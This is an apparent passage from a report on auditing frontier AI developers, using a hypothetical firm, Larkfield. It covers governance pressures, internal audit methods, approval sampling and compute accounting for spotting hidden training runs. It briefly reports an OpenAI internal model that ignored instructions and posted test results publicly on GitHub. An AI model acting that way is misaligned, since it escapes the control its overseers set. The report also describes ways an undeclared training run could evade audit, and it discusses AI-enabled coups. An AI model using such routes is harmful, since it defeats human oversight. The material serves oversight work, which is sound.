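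A supplier could also apply pressure directly. Suppose Larkfield cannot pay one of its cloud providers in March and asks for six more months. The provider, which resells Larkfield's models, agrees on condition that the next model goes on sale in April, and so overrules the safety committee without casting a vote. But a supplier that owns shares also has a reason to keep its customer solvent and out of scandal. There is no public evidence that Google or Amazon has ever pushed Anthropic to release a model early.

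The auditor should record what each major supplier has invested in the developer, what the developer owes it, whether it holds any weights, and how quickly it could cut off service. The suppliers' finances matter too. Anthropic has a $44.6 billion contract with Nscale, a cloud company that still lacks binding financing for it. Nvidia has considered guaranteeing Nscale's debt, which could let Nvidia take possession of a data centre if Nscale defaulted. An auditor would ask what happens to any weights on the machines when a data centre changes hands.

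### Government orders

In the summer of 2026, the United States government showed that it could overrule a developer faster than any shareholder could. Anthropic had released Fable, a commercial version of its powerful Mythos model with strict safeguards. A few days later, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, officials learned of a jailbreak (a way around some of the safeguards) and demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable. It remains unclear how serious the jailbreak was or how precisely officials described it to Anthropic.

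The government then used an export control order, which is normally used to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the company's customers had no warning, and that the government had not published criteria for such a decision or a process for reinstatement. In the same period, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. By then, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June, had directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models up to thirty days before release.

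De Mooy accepts that officials may reasonably review models with advanced hacking abilities. She wants them to publish what triggers a review, let developers release the model if the review's time limit expires, and give developers written reasons and an appeal. Without such rules, an auditor has no standard for judging whether an order was proper.

The auditor can still establish what happened inside the company. The file should contain the order and its legal basis, a list of the models it covered, and the time each one went offline. It should also show whether researchers kept using the models internally and who agreed the terms for restoring service. Those nineteen days also amount to the kind of tested stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for. They are unusually good evidence that Anthropic can take its models off the market, but they don't show that anyone inside the company would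 do so without an order.

A government can also punish a company for being too restrictive. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies tied to hostile states. A California judge called this unlawful retaliation in August, but a divided appeals court upheld a separate designation in September. The auditor should ask to see any official demands to loosen safeguards, as well as any orders to stop.

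### Whether special structures hold

The best evidence that special structures protect a company's mission comes from OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but kept that oversight after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. They could intervene because OpenAI began as a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. An ordinary company's investors could have agreed to the change among themselves.

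Anthropic offers weaker evidence. The Business Times credits the founders' control with letting Amodei refuse the Pentagon at some commercial risk. But the founders' share did not yet exist when the dispute began, and the refusal shows only what determined founders can do. The trust has not publicly overruled the company on a safety question, so nobody knows whether it could.

The best evidence on the other side also comes from OpenAI. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Neither investors nor staff had a vote on the board, but Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, and nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back after five days, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

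Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter compare this with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted independent directors who could override the parent to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overruled them and gave the distributor permanent rights. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians with too much power harm investors and then lose the mission.

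They preferred Anthropic's structure because a supermajority of investors could end the trust, which would discourage the trustees from overreaching. They wrote this before the prospectus was public, and the argument is now much weaker. Public shareholders cannot take back the trust's seats while the founders' share exists, so for now the founders and employees are best placed to restrain the trust, even though it is supposed to check their decisions. Each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* argues that seven like-minded people with so much money at risk will seldom challenge one another.

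Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. An auditor is better placed to check, because if the nonprofit has delayed a launch or forced a change, the minutes and emails should show it. Outsiders may see only that a product came out slightly late.

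At two of these three companies, the guardians lost soon after they used their power. Three companies is a small sample, but guardians seem to do best when someone outside the company can enforce the rules in court, and worst when their opponents can cripple the business by leaving. Larkfield's auditor should therefore also find out how many of its researchers could move to a competitor within a month, and how much each would lose if the safety committee delayed a launch.

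## Testing internal controls and board oversight

Larkfield's safety committee can refuse only the launches it knows about, even if the founder never interferes with it. If an engineer can start a training run without telling anyone, or a manager can waive a test by email, the committee's veto has little effect. The auditor therefore checks whether staff follow the company's policies, and whether the board finds out when they don't.

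### Who runs the controls and who checks them

Large companies usually divide this work among three groups. At Larkfield, the engineers who train models and look after the weight store operate the controls by requesting approvals, running the required tests and keeping the logs. A risk team writes the rules, advises the engineers and checks whether they comply. Internal audit tests the work of both groups and reports to a committee of the board, so that managers cannot suppress its findings.

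METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the European code, uses similar categories: ownership of a risk, support, oversight and assurance. The auditor can test this division of roles by taking one control, such as the second approval for opening the weights, and asking who fills each role. Suppose Larkfield's head of security designed the rule, reviews the log every month and signs the annual statement that the rule works. She is then checking her own work, though the organisation chart may show three groups.

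The groups may also fail to cover part of the company. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's internal monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs when METR's review began.

### Setting up internal audit

Internal audit is routine at banks and listed companies, but frontier developers have mostly bought outside tests of particular models and standard security certifications. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking governance and controls across a whole company. It sets out four choices for a developer starting internal audit: what the audits cover, who conducts them, how often they take place and what information auditors may access.

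On scope, they compare audits at three levels:

| Level | What internal audit examines | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, safety filters | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, weight protection, incident response | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Decision rights, board oversight, escalation, overrides | Slowly | Low | Low |
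| All three together | The links between them as well | Slowly | High | Medium |

Only a model-level audit measures the danger directly, but its findings go out of date as people discover new ways round the safeguards, and it doesn't test whether a thief could copy the weights. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of a system-level audit. They can establish whether Larkfield would notice a jailbreak, though not how often jailbreaks succeed. Governance audits are cheap because they rely on interviews and documents, which may not reflect what staff do. Equifax, the American credit bureau, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but its staff had left a known flaw unpatched.

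The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment, without measurements from AI companies, and the governance rating looks too optimistic. Anthropic added its founders' controlling share between two drafts of the same prospectus. Gomez and colleagues themselves note that the company doubled its staff to 1,300 by 2025, and that such growth can disrupt established procedures and reporting lines. Larkfield would do better to repeat its governance audit after every reorganisation than to wait for a fixed date.

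A company can employ its own auditors, hire a firm to do all the work, or combine the two. Employees know the systems and keep sensitive information inside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence, and an auditor recruited from the safety team may end up testing controls she designed. An outside firm can start quickly and has practised methods, but it needs a lot of sensitive material and may hope to sell the company consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists for particular jobs and can keep the most sensitive evidence to herself. The main drawback of this mix is confusion over who is responsible for a finding. Companies can change the mix as they grow. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work, and did most of it in-house by 2024.

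Deciding how often to audit is harder. In most industries, internal auditors visit high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly visit would catch about one release in three. Auditing everything quarterly would take up the time of the safety staff who run the tests. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits for governance and stable systems, more frequent audits for the areas that change fastest or after an incident, and quick reviews of six to eight weeks for unexpected events. Software can check logs continuously, but someone then has to audit the software as well. Revising the audit plan takes much less work than carrying it out, so Larkfield has little excuse for leaving its plan unchanged all year.

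The last choice is what material auditors can access. Organisation charts, board minutes and written procedures show what a company intends. Auditors also need interviews and incident records to learn what people do, as well as logs and test results for technical controls. An internal auditor who sees only the organisation charts, minutes and procedures can judge how well a control is designed, but can't tell whether it works in practice.

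Larkfield's external auditor can save time by using internal audit's results after repeating some of the tests. The external auditor also checks how independent the internal auditors are of management. Evidence includes who can dismiss the chief audit executive, which planned audits management cancelled, and how many old findings remain unfixed.

### Design and operation

A control can fail because it would not work even if everyone followed it, or because people do not follow it. Auditors call the first a design failure and the second an operating failure, and they test for each separately.

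Suppose Larkfield requires approval for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. An engineer trains a model for 6 × 10²⁵ operations, saves it, and starts a second run of the same size from the saved copy. The finished model has used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and nobody needed to approve either run. The engineer obeyed the rule, so a test of compliance would find nothing wrong. The rule itself is flawed, and Larkfield can fix it by applying the threshold to all the compute that has gone into a model.

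To test whether the repaired rule works, the auditor can try to break it. Larkfield's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, should now refuse any large job without a valid approval number. The auditor submits a harmless large job with an invented number. If the job starts, the control has failed. If the scheduler refuses it, the control worked at the time of the test, but the auditor still needs records to find out whether it worked in February.

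Design comes first, because there is little point in proving that staff faithfully followed a rule that could not stop anything.

### Following one training run from request to record

In a walkthrough, auditors trace a single case through a process to learn how it works in practice. Larkfield's auditor could use a rule from METR's template as the criterion, if Larkfield has adopted it. Under the template, the company runs light tests each time a model's effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) doubles. It also runs tests before giving new teams access to the model or giving the model new tools. Development continues only while the company judges the risk acceptable. METR offers the template as an example and does not recommend it as sufficient.

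Larkfield's last model used 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and the next will use 2 × 10²⁶, eight times as many. If the algorithms have not changed, that is three doublings, so tests fall due at 5 × 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶. The file for the run might contain the following:

1. **Request, 2 March.** The head of research asks to start the run and states its purpose, size and location. The auditor compares these details with the settings of the job that ran.
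2. **Evidence, 5 March.** The risk team reports on the last model's tests and on whether security is strong enough for the abilities it expects. The auditor reads the full report and confirms its date.
3. **Challenge, 6 March.** A security engineer objects that 40 people could read the half-trained weights on the new cluster. The auditor looks for a written answer.
4. **Decision, 9 March.** The chief scientist approves the run on condition that Larkfield cuts the 40 people to 10 before the first tests. The auditor checks that she had the authority to decide.
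5. **Exception, 4 April.** The run reaches 5 × 10²⁵ operations while the testers are busy with a launch, and the head of research asks to postpone the tests for ten days. The file should show who agreed, for what reason, with what extra precautions and until when.
6. **Outcome, 14 April.** The testers record their results, and someone confirms that the access list is down to 10.

The auditor then compares the file with records that the people named in it did not write. If the scheduler shows that the job started on 7 March, the approval two days later could not have stopped it from starting, however careful the discussion was. If the exception form is dated 4 April but its author created it on the 12th, the testers probably missed their deadline and someone backdated the form. Larkfield might have an innocent explanation for either discrepancy, and the auditor should hear it before writing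 a finding.

A granted exception does not necessarily count against the company. Testers get overloaded, and a ten-day delay with a named approver and an end date may be sensible. Exceptions become a problem when they have no end date, or when so many teams have one that the rule no longer applies in practice.

### How many approvals to check

One walkthrough cannot show how often the process fails. Suppose Larkfield issued 5,000 approvals last year, and the auditor picks 60 at random and finds nothing wrong. If a fraction *p* of all approvals were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The auditor finds the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

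> (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The auditor can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that no more than 4.9 percent of approvals were faulty. This is weaker than it sounds, since 4.9 percent of 5,000 is more than 240 approvals. To bring the limit below 1 percent, the auditor needs a larger clean sample:

> *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so 299 approvals

A limit of 0.1 percent would take 2,995 clean approvals by the same formula. The formula assumes that the list is much longer than the sample, so a list of 5,000 would require fewer, but an auditor checking that many might as well have software check the whole list. If one of the 60 approvals is bad, the limit rises from 4.9 to about 7.7 percent.

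These figures hold only if the auditor draws the sample at random. Picking approvals from weekends or the week before a launch will probably turn up more faults and is also worth doing, but the auditor cannot draw exact conclusions about the whole list from those approvals.

The calculation also fails if the list is incomplete. Suppose Larkfield's approval register contains 300 large training jobs, all properly signed, but the scheduler's log contains 340. Nobody approved the other 40, so the true failure rate is 40 ÷ 340, or about 12 percent. An auditor who sampled the register, or even read all of it, would find no faults, because unapproved jobs are never entered in it.

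To find jobs that ran without approval, the auditor should sample jobs from the scheduler's log and look for the approval that matches each one. The approvers should have no control over that log, and the auditor should check whether anyone can run jobs without using the scheduler. Tracing approvals to jobs catches cases where somebody used an approval for a small experiment to run a much larger one.

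### Overrides, interviews and complaints

An override happens when someone with authority goes ahead despite a failed test or an objection. Gomez and colleagues suggest searching unredacted minutes for launches that went ahead with unresolved safety concerns, and comparing each launch with the company's numerical risk limits. They would also look for decisions that the framework stopped or substantially changed. If Larkfield's testers raised serious objections to four models last year, but all four launched on schedule and the override log is empty, the auditor has reason to read the emails from the weeks of those launches.

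OpenAI has provided one public example of a framework for internal use having some effect, or at least of managers acting voluntarily. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the company withdrew an unreleased model from its own staff after several incidents. In one, the model ignored instructions and posted its test results publicly on GitHub. No law required the withdrawal, and staff lost a popular tool. OpenAI restored access after improving its safeguards. An auditor would ask for the records of both decisions. The records of the second would probably be more informative, because someone had to judge that the new safeguards were good enough while colleagues were waiting to use the model.

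Interviews help explain what the records leave out. The auditor chooses interviewees from the logs, including junior staff, and speaks to them without their managers. "When did you last refuse a request, and what happened next?" is much harder to answer from the policy manual than "Do you follow the approval policy?", which encourages people to say yes. If several of Larkfield's approvers say they get too many requests to read the attached test results, the auditor can check the timestamps. A typical gap of 40 seconds between request and approval would support their account.

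Complaints channels need a separate test, because a lack of complaints may mean that staff have no concerns or that they are afraid to report them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risk report dangers anonymously, and to update them every month on the company's response. With the board committee's agreement, Larkfield's auditor could send a harmless test report and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can act. The auditor could also check whether managers named in a report can read it, and what happened to the pay and careers of people who complained under their own names. The auditor should give staff a separate way to contact it, because some of them will not trust any channel that Larkfield runs.

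### A public map and a decision register

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every developer publish part of this information. A *governance map* would list who holds each important power, who can override them, and which body must hear about an override. A *decision register* would record, for each major decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. Staff would write the entry before acting. If a manager overrode a warning, the entry would name the manager.

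Most of the register would stay confidential. The public would see that an entry existed, who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone had challenged it and how it turned out. An independent supervisor would hold the evidence and the challengers' names, so that a junior engineer could object without risking her job. The researchers acknowledge that even a description of who holds which powers shows outsiders where to apply pressure, and that a record of a decision may describe a weakness.

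One proposed addition is a register of AI agents, with a named owner, a one-line purpose, minimal permissions and an expiry date for each. At Larkfield, such a register might have exposed the agent that could approve its owner's requests to open the weights.

A company could easily run the scheme badly. Staff could log objections too late to change the decision, or the company could define "major decision" so narrowly that only launches count. People who fear blame may also choose whatever is easiest to defend. The researchers therefore want reviews to judge whether the decider disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, regardless of the outcome. They think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more revealing than the number stopped. A company could inflate the count of changed decisions too, by recording trivial objections and accepting them.

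No frontier developer has tried the whole scheme, and three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. But the first step takes few resources, and Larkfield could publish a map without waiting for its rivals. Its auditor could then compare the map with the permissions in the company's systems. The map would be wrong if, for example, it listed the chief scientist as the sole approver of large runs but the scheduler also accepted approvals from six other accounts.

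### What reaches the board

Larkfield's board committee can act only on what it hears, and managers often understate problems when they report them upward. The auditor can measure this by tracing each of the year's most serious internal findings into the board's papers. An engineer writes in May that three accounts can open the weights without a second approval. In June the risk team summarizes this as "some legacy access". In September the committee reads that access management is improving. Nobody has lied, but the committee does not know that the two-person rule does not work.

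The auditor then looks at what the committee did with the reports it received. Minutes that only note each report suggest a passive committee. If the minutes record decisions with an owner and a deadline, the auditor can check whether they were carried out. Committee members should also be able to meet the chief audit executive without managers present and to hire their own experts, and the auditor can ask when they last did either.

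Auditors can also compare what the committee was told with what the developer told California. Under SB 53, the largest developers send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Transformer reports that these summaries are confidential and that the law sets no minimum standard for them. If Larkfield told the state about a risk in March but didn't tell the committee, or told the committee but not the state, someone chose what to tell each of them.

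Companies may already have a committee that looks suitable for receiving safety findings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts a company from some requirements for independent directors but not from having an independent audit committee. Audit committees mainly oversee the accounts, so an auditor has to read the committee's charter to see whether safety findings go there, to another committee or to nobody.

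### What a Sarbanes-Oxley audit covers

A developer that lists its shares in the United States also comes under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed. Section 404 requires managers to assess every year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting works. At larger companies, section 404(b) requires the financial auditor to give a separate opinion on the same question. A newly listed company can leave both the assessment and the opinion out of its first annual report.

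A financial audit uses much the same methods as a governance audit, but it examines the accounts. Larkfield's financial auditor would test who can approve a cloud provider's bill, who can change the accounting software, and whether an employee could record a sale that never took place. A launch without the safety committee's review, or an engineer who could copy the weights single-handedly, would not normally matter to this auditor because neither makes the accounts wrong. The two audits overlap where they cover the same systems, so it would be a problem for both auditors if people who leave Larkfield kept their user accounts on the company-wide login system.

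The opinion also covers controls only as they stand at the end of the financial year. A control that failed from January to November could pass if the company repaired it early enough for the auditor to test it before year-end. Larkfield's two-person criterion covers every day of a six-month period, so a late repair would not make up for earlier failures.

Investors in a new developer may wait some time for this opinion. Anthropic registered as a non-accelerated filer, and companies in that category do not need one. Under the present rules, a company of its size leaves the category after 12 months of reporting. If Anthropic's financial year ends in December, the first opinion would cover its controls at the end of 2027. Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* reports that in May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed extending the 12 months to 60. That would move the first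 opinion to the end of 2031. Managers would still have to assess the controls themselves, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Transformative Capital Markets Reforms* notes. The SEC had not adopted the change by October.

The SEC mainly aims to spare smaller companies the expense. It estimates that the proposal would exempt 81 percent of reporting companies, which together make up only about 6.5 percent of the market by the value of publicly held shares. George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler rules but opposes the proposal as drafted. Georgiev (2026) argues that Congress meant this kind of relief to be a temporary on-ramp for new companies, and that the SEC would make it the permanent default for most of them. A frontier developer that had recently started reporting would benefit whatever its size, because the five-year wait depends on how long a company has been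 reporting.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) wants a similar delay for internal audit. Its proposal would give newly listed companies five years, instead of the current one, to set up an internal audit function. Mondaq's *NYSE Seeks To Extend Internal Audit Transition Period To Five Years* explains that the exchange thinks managers at young companies have too many other demands on them. Cohn (2026) reports in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* that the Institute of Internal Auditors, whose members would lose work, has asked the SEC to reject the idea. The rule would not affect Anthropic, which chose Nasdaq. But if the SEC accepted both proposals, a developer that listed on the NYSE next year could spend about five years with no internal audit function and no outside opinion on its financial controls.

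A governance auditor can use the financial auditor's work where it exists. If the financial auditor has tested whether the ledger includes every cloud and data-centre bill, the ledger is a good place to start looking for computers the company has not mentioned.

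## Accounting for the developer's computing power

Larkfield tells its auditor that it rents 98,000 AI chips from two cloud providers. The auditor finds payments to a server manufacturer in Larkfield's ledger and asks about them. The finance team then finds an invoice for 2,000 more chips, which are in a research lab. The chips were left out by accident, because the lab paid for them from its own budget and whoever compiled the total had looked only at cloud contracts.

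Compute accounting starts with finding every chip, then compares the work those chips could have done with the work the developer declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a company would show that it had not carried out a forbidden training run. The company would keep a register of what its chips did, let someone check it, and show that the chip-hours (one chip for one hour) left unaccounted for are too few for such a run. The paper is about treaties between governments, but an auditor can use the same argument to test whether Larkfield trained a large model without telling its safety committee.

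The work has four steps:

1. List every chip the company owned or rented during the period.
2. Confirm the list against purchase, cloud, power and site records.
3. Match the chip-hours to declared jobs.
4. Trace each large job to an approval.

### Listing the chips

For each chip, the list should give the type, serial number, location, owner, and the dates it entered and left service. It should also show which chips shared a fast network, because current methods of training frontier models depend on one. Without that information, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a developer could report some of its training and conceal the rest.

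The developer should also explain why chips leave its list. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, Larkfield would replace around 450 of its 100,000 chips a year. If its list shows 5,000 scrapped in a year, the auditor should ask where they went.

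Developers can buy chips from Nvidia, from server builders such as Dell, or through resellers, so the auditor searches the ledger for payments to all of them. Some computing never appears there as a payment, for example when an investor supplies it as free credits or a subsidiary holds the contract. The auditor therefore also reads the investment agreements and the subsidiaries' accounts.

Electricity bills provide a rough check at any site that only the developer uses. Suppose a site has 40,000 listed chips, and each draws at most 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The site should need no more than 56 megawatts. If the bills show an average of 70 megawatts, the unexplained 14 megawatts could power 10,000 more chips.

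Even records that agree with each other may be false. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme was to show inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of the missing servers. An auditor who has seen only the paperwork should say so in the report.

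### What cloud providers can confirm

Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they know how many chips each customer used and for how long. Larkfield's auditor should ask both providers to send their records directly, as financial auditors ask a bank to confirm a client's balance. The auditor could also ask other large providers whether Larkfield has an account with them.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judged that providers could probably recognise large-scale training and customer use from data they already collect, and estimate how many operations were involved. Providers could not check the details of a job without seeing the customer's code or data. A provider might therefore confirm that 20,000 of Larkfield's chips spent two months on what looked like training, but not which model they trained.

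A developer can also split its work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form so that someone can add up the figures. Larkfield's auditor can do this if it knows about every provider the developer uses.

This evidence is most useful when the provider has no stake in the audit's result. Anthropic's cloud providers include investors in the company, and Google DeepMind's parent runs its data centres, so an auditor of either developer would need to rely more on purchase and electricity records.

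### From chips to operations

To find out how much calculation a set of chips could have done, the auditor uses a formula that Avellar and Grunewald recommend for cloud providers:

> FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

A chip's peak is the fastest it can calculate in theory. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, which is always less than one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

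Suppose each of Larkfield's 100,000 chips has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Running at that speed for a year, they would perform:

> 10¹⁵ × 31,536,000 × 100,000 ≈ 3.15 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The auditor wants to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for a frontier model under California's SB 53. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips could perform 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the year, so the hidden run would need about 7.9 percent of all chip-hours. At 60 percent, they could perform 1.89 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the hidden run would need only 5.3 percent.

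An efficient run is therefore easier to hide, so the auditor has to keep unexplained use below the lower figure, 46 million of the year's 876 million chip-hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) reports that developers commonly reach around 50 percent of peak speed in training, so assuming 60 percent leaves some margin. The choice of peak matters as much, because many chips calculate about twice as fast with less precise numbers. A run that exploited this fully would need only 2.6 percent of the year's chip-hours.

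A hidden training run is much harder to rule out at the largest companies. An H100 has a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. OpenAI has an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 60 percent utilisation would take about 0.3 percent of its chip-hours for a year. Baker and colleagues warn that a small fraction of total compute could fall within the margin of error. An auditor of such a company may have to settle for ruling out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 3.1 percent.

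### Matching chip-hours to jobs

Larkfield's scheduler and its providers' bills might produce this account for the year:

| Declared use | Chip-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training its new model | 150 | 17.1% |
| Research experiments | 200 | 22.8% |
| Serving customers | 350 | 40.0% |
| Staff use of models | 44 | 5.0% |
| Idle or under repair | 70 | 8.0% |
| Unexplained | 62 | 7.1% |
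| Total | 876 | 100% |

At 60 percent utilisation, the unexplained hours are enough for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though an auditor who assumed 40 percent would conclude that they were too few for a run of 10²⁶. When the auditor asks again, Larkfield's engineers find that 25 million of the hours went on jobs that crashed and restarted without a project name. The remaining 37 million, or 4.2 percent, could have supported at most 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

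The auditor also has to test the hours that Larkfield has explained, because a company could hide one run inside another. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating how many hours a declared job should have taken:

> chip-hours needed = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Larkfield says its new model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and 150 million chip-hours to train. At 60 percent utilisation, it would have needed 93 million chip-hours. The other 57 million would be enough to train a second model using 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

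Baker and colleagues would credit the developer only with the hours an efficient run needs, so that it could not hide work by pretending to be inefficient. This could cause false alarms, since Larkfield may have trained its model at 37 percent utilisation, which would account for all 150 million hours. Before treating the difference as suspicious, the auditor should check utilisation logs, crash reports and earlier runs on the same chips. Independent sensors or a partial re-run of the job would be stronger evidence.

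Repeated work can also cause an innocent discrepancy. During training, chips often recalculate results instead of storing them, to save memory. If Larkfield estimates the operations from the model's design, its figure will leave out these repeats, whereas a counter on the chip will include them. The auditor and the company need to agree on which figure to use before they compare results.

The auditor also needs evidence of idle time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an account in which the declared work adds up to the data centres' full capacity and idle chips are also verified. Larkfield's 70 million idle hours are more than a hidden run would need, so the auditor should check that the chips drew little power during those hours.

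The label "serving customers" can also mislead, because a company can use the machines that serve customers to have a model write training data for its successor. The auditor should ask what happened to the output of any large job that had no outside customer.

Staff can help test the account. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, and Baker and colleagues suggest showing them the declarations about their own work. An engineer who spent four months on a model, for example, will notice if the register records only three weeks for it.

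Finally, the auditor traces each large job to its approval. Larkfield may have only a few dozen jobs above a million chip-hours, so the auditor can check them all instead of drawing a sample.

### What the total can miss

The account covers only the chips on the list. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other countries to avoid some kinds of hardware check. Scher and Thiergart also expect advances in distributed training to let several groups of around 5,000 chips work together on a large run. At 60 percent utilisation, ten such groups would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 39 days, if slow connections between them caused no delay. The auditor therefore can't ignore a site just because it is small.

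A run can also span two audits. If Larkfield started one in October and finished it in March, the run might use 2.6 percent of each year's chip-hours and stay below the limit both times. To catch this, the auditor can test every 12-month period, including those that cross the year-end, and carry unexplained chip-hours forward.

Work that builds on an existing model is harder to catch. Suppose someone at Larkfield secretly takes the new model and trains it for another 10²⁵ operations to improve its hacking ability. That takes about 0.5 percent of the year's chip-hours, but the model keeps everything it learned from the first 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the starting model came from another company that publishes its weights, the earlier computing would not be in Larkfield's account. As with Larkfield's approval threshold, the auditor should count the operations that went into the starting model.

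Some harmful uses need very little computing. A thousand chips running an unfiltered model for 30 days would use 0.08 percent of Larkfield's chip-hours, and Avellar and Grunewald caution that weapons development may not require an exceptional amount of computing. No plausible improvement in the accounts would expose such a job, so the auditor has to look for it in the records of who used which model.

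### Who can command the chips

The auditor lists everyone who can start a large job, enlarge one that is already running, or hide one, because even a complete record of past computing would not show who could redirect the chips in the future. Someone could enlarge a job by raising a team's quota, or hide one by changing its label, deleting log entries or charging it to another department.

Larkfield's head of infrastructure may be able to do all of this because he set up the system. He could start a run on Friday evening, label it as hardware testing and delete the entry on Monday. Larkfield could prevent this by requiring a second person's approval for any allocation above 1 percent of its chips and copying the logs to a system he can't alter. The auditor can then ask him to try to raise a quota alone.

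A chief executive without an account on the scheduler may still control it if the head of infrastructure does whatever the chief executive asks. Interviews are the best way to find this out. The auditor could ask the engineers who allocate chips whether a senior manager has ever told them to skip the approval process, and how they responded.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers the most extreme abuse of this power. People who want to seize a government have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. The paper argues that advanced AI could replace many of those soldiers and officials, so a small group with exclusive access to it might succeed alone. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) connects the danger to models that companies use internally. Such models may give a company abilities in intelligence analysis and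 cyberwarfare that only states have had, without the democratic checks that apply to states.

Computing power matters here because it determines how many copies of a model someone can run. If one copy of Larkfield's best model needs 16 chips, an executive who controlled a fifth of the fleet could run 1,250 copies at once. No one is known to have attempted a coup this way, and how capable the models would have to be is guesswork. But requiring a second approval for large allocations takes little effort, and would also stop an executive from using the chips for a private venture.

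### Internal models and promises to safety teams

Larkfield's staff used 44 million chip-hours running models, equivalent to about 5,000 chips working all year. The auditor should ask for this figure broken down by model version and by team. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may not know about unannounced internal systems by default. The auditor can use the breakdown to look for such systems by comparing the versions that ran with the versions the safety committee reviewed. A version that used 3 million chip-hours and that the committee has never heard of would be an audit finding.

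Auditors can use the same records to check whether a developer has kept a promise to reserve computing power for safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune reported the following year that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it did not cover compute the company acquired later. If a developer's computing power grew eightfold, 20 percent of the original amount would be 2.5 percent of the new total.

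Suppose Larkfield promises 10 percent of its compute to safety. That is 88 million chip-hours if the promise covers all its compute, but 35 million if it covers just training and experiments. Larkfield could also reach its target by counting the filters that screen customers' messages, which it would have to run anyway. The auditor should settle what counts as total compute and what counts as safety before looking at the numbers. The auditor should then check when the safety team got its chips, because a team that receives its whole allocation in December, after the year's launches, has had little chance to influence them.

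### The secrecy objection

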